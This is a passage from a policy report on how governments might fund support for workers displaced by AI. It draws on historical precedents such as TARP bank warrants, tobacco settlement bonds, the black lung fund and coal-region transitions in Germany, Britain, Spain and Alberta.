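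The US government has used warrants on a large scale. In the 2008–09 financial crisis, the Treasury invested about $205 billion in banks and took ten-year warrants from those with listed shares. The warrants let it buy stock worth 15 percent of each investment at the share price of the time. The Treasury raised about $8 billion from the warrants, or 4 percent of the money invested, on top of dividends and repaid capital. Goldman Sachs paid $1.1 billion to buy back its warrants in 2009.

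The Treasury sold most of the warrants early. In December 2009 it auctioned warrants on 88 million JPMorgan Chase shares for about $950 million. When they expired in October 2018, the shares were above $100 and the strike price was about $42, so the Treasury would have made more than $5 billion by waiting. A panel that Congress set up to oversee the rescue also calculated that the first 11 banks to buy back their warrants paid about two-thirds of what the warrants were worth.

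The bank warrants worked because banks needed capital within days and Congress had made warrants a condition of the money. AI companies might accept similar terms in return for federal loans, land or electricity connections, but a company that can raise billions from private investors has less reason to. Like any AI shareholding, warrants would also do badly if AI companies competed on price.

### The tobacco settlement bonds

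American states have already sold a future revenue stream to investors for cash. In November 1998, 46 states settled lawsuits against the big cigarette companies over the cost of treating smokers. The companies agreed to pay the states every year, indefinitely. Roughly, and before various deductions, the payment follows this rule:

*this year's payment* = *last year's payment* × (1 + *f*) × (1 − *q*)

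Here *f* is inflation or 3 percent, whichever is higher, and *q* is the fall in the companies' cigarette shipments. If shipments fall 3 percent a year, payments stay almost level, but if they fall 10 percent, payments drop about 7 percent. Colorado Legislative Council Staff report that shipments fell by over 10 percent before the 2025 payment, and that Colorado's share dropped 7.2 percent, from $83.0 million to $77.0 million. They expect the state to receive $65.2 million in 2028.

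Many states and counties set up shell corporations, gave them the right to future tobacco settlement payments and had them sell bonds that the payments would repay. Buyers had no claim on the government's other revenue. Truthout's *Investors Haul in Nearly Half the Tobacco Settlement Cash*, which covers a ProPublica investigation, reports that supporters said this let governments spend at once and moved the risk of smaller payments to investors. The arrangement was expensive, with investors taking nearly half of the settlement money each year.

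Smoking fell faster than the forecasts behind the bonds had assumed. In 2012 the rating agency Moody's warned that nearly 75 percent of the highest-rated tobacco bonds would default if cigarette sales fell by about 3 percent a year, and shipments had been falling by about 4 percent a year since 1997 (Bond Case Briefs, *Drop in Smoking Threatens Embattled Tobacco Bonds*, 2014). Payments stay flat when sales fall by 3 percent a year, so the warning implies that many of the bonds needed payments to grow. By 2024 the states were receiving a combined $5.8 billion a year, the least since the payments began (Bloomberg, *Riskiest Tobacco Bonds Slide as a Drop in Smoking Hits Payments*, 2024).

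The first tobacco bond default came in June 2026, when the shell corporation of Nassau County, on Long Island, skipped a $36 million payment, according to The Star's *Default shakes a US$80bil corner of Muni Market* (2026). According to Tobacco Reporter, its bonds traded at 52 cents on the dollar that week, and banks had already told it they saw no way to refinance. Ohio's issuer had to draw $24.9 million from its reserves to help meet an $81.6 million interest payment, according to Octus, a financial news service. New York City restructured its bonds in 2006 and 2017, but the New York City Comptroller's *Up In Smoke* (2025) still projects a default. Lipton (2026), in *Why tobacco bond investors must look beyond headline default risk*, expects more isolated failures but no market-wide collapse.

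The governments succeeded in transferring the risk, so Nassau County does not have to repay the investors from its other taxes. But they have already spent much of the money. The Government Accountability Office found that from fiscal 2000 to 2005 the states put about 30 percent of their tobacco money into health care, 23 percent into closing budget shortfalls and less than 4 percent into reducing smoking. A state that sells thirty years of payments to close one year's shortfall cannot sell them again to close the next year's.

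A national government could sell AI revenue in the same way. In the $600 billion example, it could offer investors the first $50 billion a year of the new revenue for 20 years from year four. If investors accepted a return of 4 percent, they would pay about $604 billion in year one, enough to cover the whole gap. If they wanted 8 percent because the revenue might not arrive, they would pay about $390 billion. The $214 billion difference is what the government would pay to pass on the risk. The United States could borrow at close to 4 percent and keep the risk itself, so selling makes sense only if it seriously fears a permanent shortfall.

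Investors would also worry that Congress might cut an AI tax. Cigarette companies owe their payments under a court-approved settlement, which lobbyists cannot get repealed. New York State alone has received about $20 billion from it over more than 25 years, under changing governments. An AI tax would exist only by statute, so investors would want a contract promising compensation if Congress cut the rate.

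Cigarette makers outside the tobacco settlement gained customers, and the companies inside it sought to reduce their payments because they had lost market share. A claim on today's leading AI companies would shrink in the same way if new or foreign rivals took their business.

### The cost of binding later voters

Courts protect contracts and property better than they protect taxes. In 1962 New York and New Jersey promised bondholders of the Port Authority, which runs the region's bridges and airports, that the agency would limit its spending on loss-making railways. The states repealed the promise in 1974, and in 1977 the Supreme Court ruled that New Jersey had violated the Constitution's ban on state laws that impair contracts. That ban does not apply to Congress, but the federal government may owe damages when a new law breaks its contracts. In 1996 the Court held the government liable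 for damages to savings banks after a new law broke promises that regulators had made to them.

The same difference exists within Alaska's fund. The state constitution protects the fund's capital, while an ordinary law sets the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's highest court upheld the cut. Yelizarova contrasts Alaska's dividend with the payments to members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, who receive $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue as a legal entitlement under tribal law.

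A commitment that is hard to undo does harm if the forecast behind it is wrong. The Port Authority promise stopped two states from spending toll money on trains after the 1973 oil crisis, when the case for public transport had become much stronger. In 2008, Chicago leased its parking meters to investors for 75 years for about $1.15 billion. The city's inspector general concluded that the lease was worth at least $974 million more. Chicago spent most of the payment within a few years, but until 2083 it must compensate the investors when it takes metered spaces out of use.

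Forecasts about AI are much less reliable than forecasts about parking. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* warns that overreacting could misallocate resources, while preparing too little could leave workers without help. It favours policies that governments can adjust as the effects on jobs become clearer. Committing the revenue in advance also raises a democratic objection, because voters in 2040 may prefer to spend it on hospitals or defence, and people who had no vote in 2026 would bear the consequences of a contract signed then.

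The objection is strongest against promises of fixed amounts. A warrant or a windfall clause commits the company in advance but costs it little if AI disappoints, and a future government could spend the proceeds as its voters wished. Dynan and colleagues make a similar case for starting early on a small scale, with a limited programme for displaced workers or modest share purchases that Congress could expand later. They did not estimate the cost of this if the feared job losses never came, but they think it might be small, because trade and technology will keep displacing workers anyway.

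## How were job losses in coal regions paid for?

Governments have paid for the decline of coal for more than fifty years with earmarked taxes, loans, company shares and ordinary budget money. Most of these schemes have run long enough to show whether the money lasted. The American black lung fund is the closest match to current proposals for an earmarked AI tax, because it combines a tax on the industry responsible with loans from the Treasury.

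### The black lung fund

Black lung is an incurable disease that miners develop from breathing coal dust. Congress created benefits for disabled miners in 1969, and in 1977 it set up the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund to move the cost from taxpayers to the coal industry. The law makes the miner's last employer pay if it can. The fund pays when that company has gone bankrupt or refuses, and while it appeals a claim, so miners do not have to wait for the courts. The benefits compensate for illness rather than a lost job. In 2026 they range from $9,523 a year for a miner with no dependents to $19,045 for one with three or more, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026).

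The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund's main income is a tax of $1.10 on each ton of coal from underground mines and $0.55 on each ton from surface mines, up to 4.4 percent of the price. Exported coal is exempt. When the tax falls short, the fund borrows from the Treasury at interest. GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2018) found that the fund had borrowed almost every year since 1979.

Congress kept treating the shortfall as temporary. It doubled the original tax rates starting in 1982, raised them by another tenth in 1986 and suspended interest on the loans for five years, according to *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* (Szymendera, Sherlock and Cilluffo, 2023). It also scheduled the rates to fall again, first at the start of 1996, then at the end of 2013 and then at the end of 2018.

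In 2008 Congress forgave $6.4 billion of the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund's debt and refinanced the other $6.5 billion at lower interest rates, according to the Labor Department's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Officials expected the fund to be free of debt by 2040, even though the same law let the coal tax rates fall by more than half after 2018. The rates did fall in 2019. Congress restored the higher rates for 2020 and 2021, let them lapse again for the first nine months of 2022 and then made them permanent. Until then, the higher rates had expiry dates, so opponents could lower the tax by delaying a vote to extend them.

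Making the rates permanent raised expected receipts for fiscal 2021–25 from $0.8 billion to nearly $1.2 billion, slightly more than the expected cost of benefits and administration but not enough to also pay the interest on past loans. The table shows the fund's budget in millions of dollars.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 132 | 115 | 115 |
| Administration | 94 | 90 | 90 |
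| Interest | 261 | 280 | 291 |
| Total | 487 | 485 | 496 |

Interest now costs the fund about two and a half times as much as benefits. In fiscal 2025 the fund's receipts covered benefits and administration but only a tenth of its interest and bond repayments. The Labor Department expects the coal tax to cover only 44 percent of benefits in 2027 and none of the interest.

The fund expects to borrow $4.24 billion from the Treasury that year, mostly to repay $3.8 billion it borrowed the year before. The loans last one year, so the fund borrows at a new interest rate each year. The Treasury Department's *Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* (2024) lists a $3.03 billion loan at about 3.9 percent. An extra percentage point of interest on $4.24 billion would cost $42 million a year, more than a third of what the fund spends on benefits.

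In September 2025 the fund's liabilities exceeded its assets by nearly $6.9 billion, according to the Treasury Department's *Required Supplementary Information*. The Treasury projected that coal tax revenue would exceed the cost of benefits and administration in fiscal 2026, but fall short every year after that until 2050, when the projection ends.

### Why the coal tax could not repay the loans

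The fund failed because coal production fell, not because more people claimed. The tax depends on tons sold, and American coal production more than halved between 2008 and 2024 as power companies switched to gas and renewable energy. Meanwhile, the number of beneficiaries in the whole programme, including the miners whose employers pay, fell from nearly 57,000 in 2004 to about 22,500 in 2025.

The same fall in demand bankrupted coal companies, which passed their obligations to the fund. A Brookings policy brief (2021) estimates that bankruptcies between 2014 and 2016 transferred about $865 million in liabilities. The Labor Department had let these companies insure themselves with too little security to cover the expected benefits. It tightened the rules in 2024, but the Trump administration has since rolled the change back, according to *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline,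 2026), a report by campaigners for stronger mine safety rules.

A simple formula shows how much a shrinking tax base reduces the debt that a government can repay:

*largest debt* = *s* ÷ (*i* + *f*)

Here *s* is next year's surplus of tax over costs, *i* is the interest rate and *f* is the percentage by which the surplus falls each year. At 4 percent interest, a steady surplus of $100 million a year can eventually repay debt of up to $2.5 billion. If the surplus falls by 4 percent a year, the limit is $1.25 billion. If it grows by 2 percent a year, *f* is minus 2 percent and the limit is $5 billion.

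A surplus also falls by a larger percentage than tax receipts do when costs stay the same. If a tax raises $300 million and costs are $250 million, a 10 percent fall in receipts cuts the surplus from $50 million to $20 million. A 20 percent fall turns it into a deficit, and the tax can then never repay the debt. The Treasury projects that the black lung fund will reach that point in 2027, when the gap that Congress financed as temporary would become permanent.

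A higher tax could in theory close the gap. Based on the Labor Department's figures, the coal tax will raise about $140 million in 2027, and other income will add about $40 million. To pay all the benefits, administration and interest without new borrowing, the tax would have to raise more than three times as much. That would require lifting its cap far above 4.4 percent of the coal price, which would push more power companies away from coal.

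Forgiving the debt again would save about $290 million a year in interest. The tax would still be too small to pay for benefits, so the fund would start borrowing again at once. Before Congress made the higher rates permanent, GAO simulated the fund's finances and found that its debt could exceed $15 billion by 2050.

The debt has also become an argument against raising benefits. A bill in Congress, the Support Our Miners Act, would increase the payments and tie them to the cost of living. King (2026), in *There's no excuse for not raising black lung benefits*, reports that when Representative Hal Rogers of Kentucky was asked to sponsor it, he did not say whether he supported higher payments, but accused Democrats of trying to destroy the fund through a "war on coal" and leaving taxpayers to pay. King, who works for the environmental group Appalachian Voices, replies that coal companies should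 pay. Meanwhile, the need for benefits is rising. Perkins and colleagues report that a government study found black lung in 32 percent of veteran underground miners in Central Appalachia, and that the rate has risen by more than 60 percent since 2018.

### The rescue of the miners' pensions

The pension plan that the United Mine Workers union set up with employers in 1974 also depended on a shrinking industry. Each bankruptcy left fewer companies to pay for retirees whose former employers no longer existed. The Congressional Research Service's *Health Benefits for Retired United Mine Workers of America Members* reported a projection that the plan would run out of money in 2022 or 2023. Murray Energy, the plan's largest remaining contributor, filed for bankruptcy in October 2019.

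Two months later, Congress ordered the Treasury to add money to the plan every year. It raised the annual limit on such payments from $490 million to $750 million, according to PLANSPONSOR's *American Miners Act Included in Budget Bill*. The limit also covers health benefits for retired miners and some payments to states and tribes for abandoned mines. The money comes from general federal revenue, so taxpayers took over a cost the industry had promised to pay.

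The rescue preserved full pensions, which averaged only about $600 a month, for a small group of retirees with powerful political supporters. Sponsors of the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Miners Act of 2019* (2019), an earlier version of the rescue, included Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, then the Republican leader, and Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia. Even if all $750 million went to displaced workers, it would give $30,000 a year to only 25,000 people, less than 1 percent of the 3 million in the $600 billion example.

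### Counties that lived on coal taxes

Taxes on coal also paid for schools and roads. Many American coal states charge a severance tax on minerals as companies extract them, and share the revenue with mining counties. Kentucky's coal severance revenue fell from about $298 million in fiscal 2012 to about $100 million in fiscal 2017. Counties also lost property tax revenue, because a closed mine and its unmined coal are worth much less.

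In 2016, the school system in Boone County, West Virginia, closed several schools and needed emergency state money to pay its teachers. Morris, Kaufman and Doshi (2019) warned in *The Risk of Fiscal Collapse in Coal-Reliant Communities* that it is often hard to tell from local accounts how much a budget depends on coal, because the money arrives through several taxes and grants. They also found that some local governments had sold bonds without properly describing the risk to investors.

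As after the China shock, the federal government paid for some of the job losses without having decided to, in this case through disability programmes. In *The Impact of Economic Conditions on Participation in Disability Programs*, Black, Daniel and Sanders (2002) studied the coal boom of the 1970s and the bust of the 1980s in Appalachia and nearby states. They found that a 10 percent fall in local earnings raised disability insurance payments by 3 to 4 percent, and payments from the separate programme for poor disabled people by 4 to 7 percent.

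Wyoming prepared better than most coal regions. Since the mid-1970s, when its coal industry was still growing, its constitution has required the state to put part of its severance taxes on coal, oil and gas into a permanent fund, which now holds more than $10 billion. Kentucky mostly spent its severance tax revenue, and by the time production collapsed there was little left to save.

### Early retirement and subsidies in the Ruhr

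West Germany had about 606,000 hard-coal workers in 1957, most of them in the industrial Ruhr region. The industry lost an average of about 10,000 jobs a year until the last mine closed in December 2018. In the 1960s, many miners who left found other work easily because labour was scarce. Later, governments paid to slow the closures and to retire older miners early.

From 1972, miners who were within about five years of a pension could leave and receive a monthly payment until their pension began. The federal government paid two-thirds of the cost and the state governments paid the rest. Younger miners moved to the mines that were still open, so the industry avoided compulsory redundancies. The system worked only because there were always older miners to retire and other mines to move to.

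The larger expense was the subsidy that kept German coal selling when imported coal was cheaper. From 1974 a surcharge on electricity bills, the "coal penny", paid for much of it. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled the surcharge unlawful because it made electricity users pay for something that benefited the whole country. From 1996 the subsidy came from the government budget. At least in Germany, the same reasoning could be used against an AI levy that charges one group for a general purpose.

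Estimates of the total subsidy vary with what they include, but most exceed €100 billion. In the mid-2000s the subsidy was around €70,000 a year for each remaining miner, more than many of them earned. The state could have saved money by paying the miners their full wages to stay at home, though suppliers and shops would still have lost business. The Ruhr has new universities and service jobs, but its unemployment is still well above the national average, and the rate in Gelsenkirchen, a former mining city, is among the highest in Germany.

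### A foundation for costs that never end

Closed mines also have permanent costs. Without constant pumping, parts of the Ruhr would flood because the ground has sunk, and mine water would reach the drinking water supply. In 2007 the federal government, two states, the mining company RAG and its union agreed to end subsidised mining by 2018, and set up the RAG foundation to pay these costs from 2019.

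The energy and steel companies that owned RAG sold it to the foundation for a symbolic one euro each. In exchange, they escaped any further responsibility for the mines. The foundation also became the owner of RAG's profitable chemical business, now called Evonik. The foundation sold a quarter of Evonik to an investment firm for €2.4 billion in 2008, listed the company on the stock market in 2013 and later invested in property and other businesses.

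The permanent costs have been roughly €300 million a year. For several years Evonik paid dividends of €1.17 a share, or about €545 million a year, so the foundation's stake of just over half brought in close to €300 million annually. Including income from its other investments, the foundation has generally earned more than it has had to spend. If it ever runs out of money, the states of North Rhine-Westphalia and Saarland must pay, and the federal government must cover a third of the cost.

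Three features made this work, and a government could copy only some of them for AI. The former owners gave up their shares to be rid of a liability, but AI companies have no comparable liability unless a law creates one. The foundation had 12 years to build up assets before its first payment. Its costs are small and predictable, since a pump uses about the same amount of electricity each year, whereas income support would rise fastest when nobody had planned for it.

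A weakness of the foundation is its heavy reliance on one company, Evonik, whose shares began trading at about €33 in 2013 and were worth around half that in 2025. Evonik kept paying dividends, which protected the foundation because it mainly needed income.

### Forty billion euros for the lignite regions

In 2020 Germany passed a law to stop burning lignite, a soft brown coal, by 2038 at the latest, and another that promised the lignite regions up to €40 billion over the same period. States and towns can spend up to €14 billion on local projects. The federal government spends the other €26 billion on railways, roads, research centres and government offices. A separate scheme pays older miners and power plant workers until they can retire.

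The lignite industry employed only about 20,000 people directly, so the €40 billion comes to as much as €2 million per job. But most of the money goes to the regions, which have millions of residents, rather than to the workers. One of the best-known projects is a new railway repair works in Cottbus, in eastern Germany, which opened in 2024 and is due to employ about 1,200 people.

Unusually, the law committed the money long before most of the jobs were due to disappear. But the aid schedule soon stopped matching the closures. In 2022 the energy company RWE agreed to stop burning lignite in the Rhineland by 2030, eight years earlier than planned, while the aid still runs until 2038.

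The economic institutes IWH and RWI published the first official evaluation in 2023, too early to measure any effect on employment. Economists at IWH have warned that the eastern regions are more likely to run short of workers than of jobs, because so many people there are close to retirement. If they are right, new public buildings will do little for growth, and spending on education and research would do more. Projects have also taken years to plan, a delay that matters less for a region that has until 2038 to adjust than it would for someone who has just lost a job.

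### Britain's rapid closures

Britain closed its mines much faster and set aside no money for the aftermath. The state-owned coal board had about 170 pits and 180,000 miners when a year-long strike against closures began in 1984. When the government privatised the industry ten years later, fewer than 20 pits were working. Miners received redundancy payments, which in 1984 were £1,000 per year of service for those under 50. A miner with 20 years' service got £20,000, roughly two years' pay.

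In *Labour Market Adjustment in Areas of Chronic Industrial Decline*, Beatty and Fothergill (1996) asked what had happened to the miners who lost their jobs, since recorded unemployment in the coalfields had hardly risen during the 1980s. Some had moved away or found other work. The largest change was that many men had stopped looking for work, and a growing number of them were counted as permanently sick. Doctors and benefit officials had some reason to classify them this way, because years underground had damaged many miners' health. Disability benefits also paid more than unemployment benefits and did not require people to look for work.

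The benefit system was still paying for the pit closures nearly two decades after the miners' strike. By the early 2000s, about one in five working-age adults in some former mining areas, such as Easington in County Durham, claimed disability benefits.

*Twenty Years On* (Beatty, Fothergill and Powell, 2007) estimated that new jobs for men in the coalfields had replaced about 60 percent of the coal jobs lost since the early 1980s. *The State of the Coalfields* (Foden, Fothergill and Gore, 2014) counted 50 jobs in these areas for every 100 working-age adults, compared with 67 across Britain. The gap in residents' employment is smaller because some commute to jobs elsewhere.

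*Job Displacement Costs of Phasing out Coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) followed British miners through earnings records and compared them with similar workers in other industries. One year after losing their jobs, the miners earned 80 to 90 percent less, partly because many had no work. Those in work earned about 40 percent less per hour. The miners were still earning less 15 years later. Over their lives, they lost four to six years of their former pay, several times what a redundancy payment replaced.

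The state did make money from one part of the settlement. When it privatised the industry, it guaranteed the miners' pensions and in return took half of any surplus in the pension fund. By 2021 it had received £4.4 billion without paying anything in, according to a parliamentary committee. The fund had done better than expected, and the guarantee had cost nothing. In 2024 a new government returned £1.5 billion of the fund's reserves to the pensioners.

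### Negotiated closures in Spain and Alberta

European Union rules required Spain to close its subsidised, loss-making coal mines by the end of 2018. The industry had already shrunk from more than 40,000 miners in the 1980s to about 2,000. In October 2018 the government, unions and mining companies agreed a deal that promised €250 million for the mining areas up to 2027. Miners aged 48 or over, or with 25 years of service, could retire early, and younger ones could take €10,000 plus 35 days' pay for each year worked. About 60 percent of the roughly 1,000 miners covered qualified for early retirement.

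For a 35-year-old miner with ten years' service, the payment was €10,000 plus almost a year's wages. This was a far better start than British miners had, but younger miners still had to find new work in regions with little of it. Bolet, Green and González-Eguino (2024), in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, found that the governing Socialist party's vote share in the next election rose by about 1.8 percentage points in coal-mining municipalities, relative to similar places without mines. The study did not measure the miners' later earnings, but it suggests that people accept closures more readily when a government settles the terms before the jobs go.

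The Canadian province of Alberta paid for its exit from coal power with a charge on the carbon emissions of large industrial companies. In 2016 it promised three electricity companies C$1.36 billion, in yearly instalments until 2030, for closing plants early. A year later it set aside C$40 million for workers. For a limited period, unemployment insurance and a provincial top-up together gave laid-off workers up to 75 percent of their former pay while they looked for work. Older workers could draw the top-up until they retired.

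The companies received more than 30 times as much as the workers' fund. Alberta's last coal plant switched to gas in 2024, well before the 2030 deadline. The carbon charge was a suitable source of funding because both coal plants and oil and gas producers paid it, so it still raised revenue after the coal plants closed.

### Comparing the cases

The costs per worker in the table are rough, because the programmes paid for different things.

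| Case | Speed | Cost per worker | Source of money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American black lung fund | Claims spread over decades | $9,523 to $19,045 a year | Coal tax and Treasury loans | Benefits paid, loans still outstanding after 47 years |
| American miners' pensions | Contributors went bankrupt over about a decade | About $600 a month | General federal revenue | Pensions saved in full |
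| Ruhr | 61 years | About €70,000 a year in the mid-2000s | Electricity surcharge, then government budgets | No compulsory redundancies, but unemployment still high |
| German lignite regions | Closures due by 2038 | Up to €2 million, mostly spent on places | Federal budget | Too early to judge |
| Britain | Most pits closed in ten years | £1,000 per year of service, then disability benefits | General revenue | Large, lasting losses of earnings |
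| Spain | Last subsidised mines closed within months | Up to €250,000, including regional aid | Government budget | Early retirement for older miners, support for the deal at the polls |
| Alberta | About eight years | Roughly C$13,000 for each of some 3,000 workers | Carbon charge on industry | Coal power ended six years early |

General revenue eventually paid for most of the support, even in the two American programmes that began with industry money. The slow cases also cost more. Germany spent far more per miner than Britain, but part of the difference arises because the British figure leaves out two decades of disability benefits and miners' lost earnings.

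### How automation differs from coal

In 1957, coal employed a little over 2 percent of West Germany's workers, about the same share as the 3 million displaced Americans in the example. Germany lost those jobs over 61 years, while the example puts all the losses in year one. As with the China shock, taxpayers in the rest of the economy could cover the cost of a small, shrinking industry.

Automation revenue, by contrast, should grow. In the $600 billion example, the debt peaked at $687 billion. Suppose the surplus from new AI revenue reached $50 billion the next year. By the formula above, at 4 percent interest, a surplus that stayed at $50 billion a year could repay up to $1.25 trillion. If it shrank by 4 percent a year, like the revenue from a declining industry, it could repay only $625 billion, so the debt would never be repaid. A growing surplus would repay it comfortably, so a loan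 that coal revenue could not support might be reasonable for AI.

That depends on which tax Congress pledges, because revenue from a narrow tax can shrink while the economy grows. The black lung tax applied only to coal, and after 2008 American power companies burned less of it, though electricity use did not collapse. Revenue from a charge per token or a claim on the profits of today's leading AI companies could shrink in the same way. Alberta's carbon charge and a general tax on profits or consumption are harder to escape by switching to something untaxed.

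The timing was also different. Coal companies paid their tax as they sold each ton, so the black lung fund's revenue arrived on time but was too small. The American and British cases therefore don't show whether a government can borrow against taxes that are large but late. The RAG foundation comes closest to solving the timing problem, since it held the shares 12 years before the bills came due, but it had no displaced workers to support while it waited.
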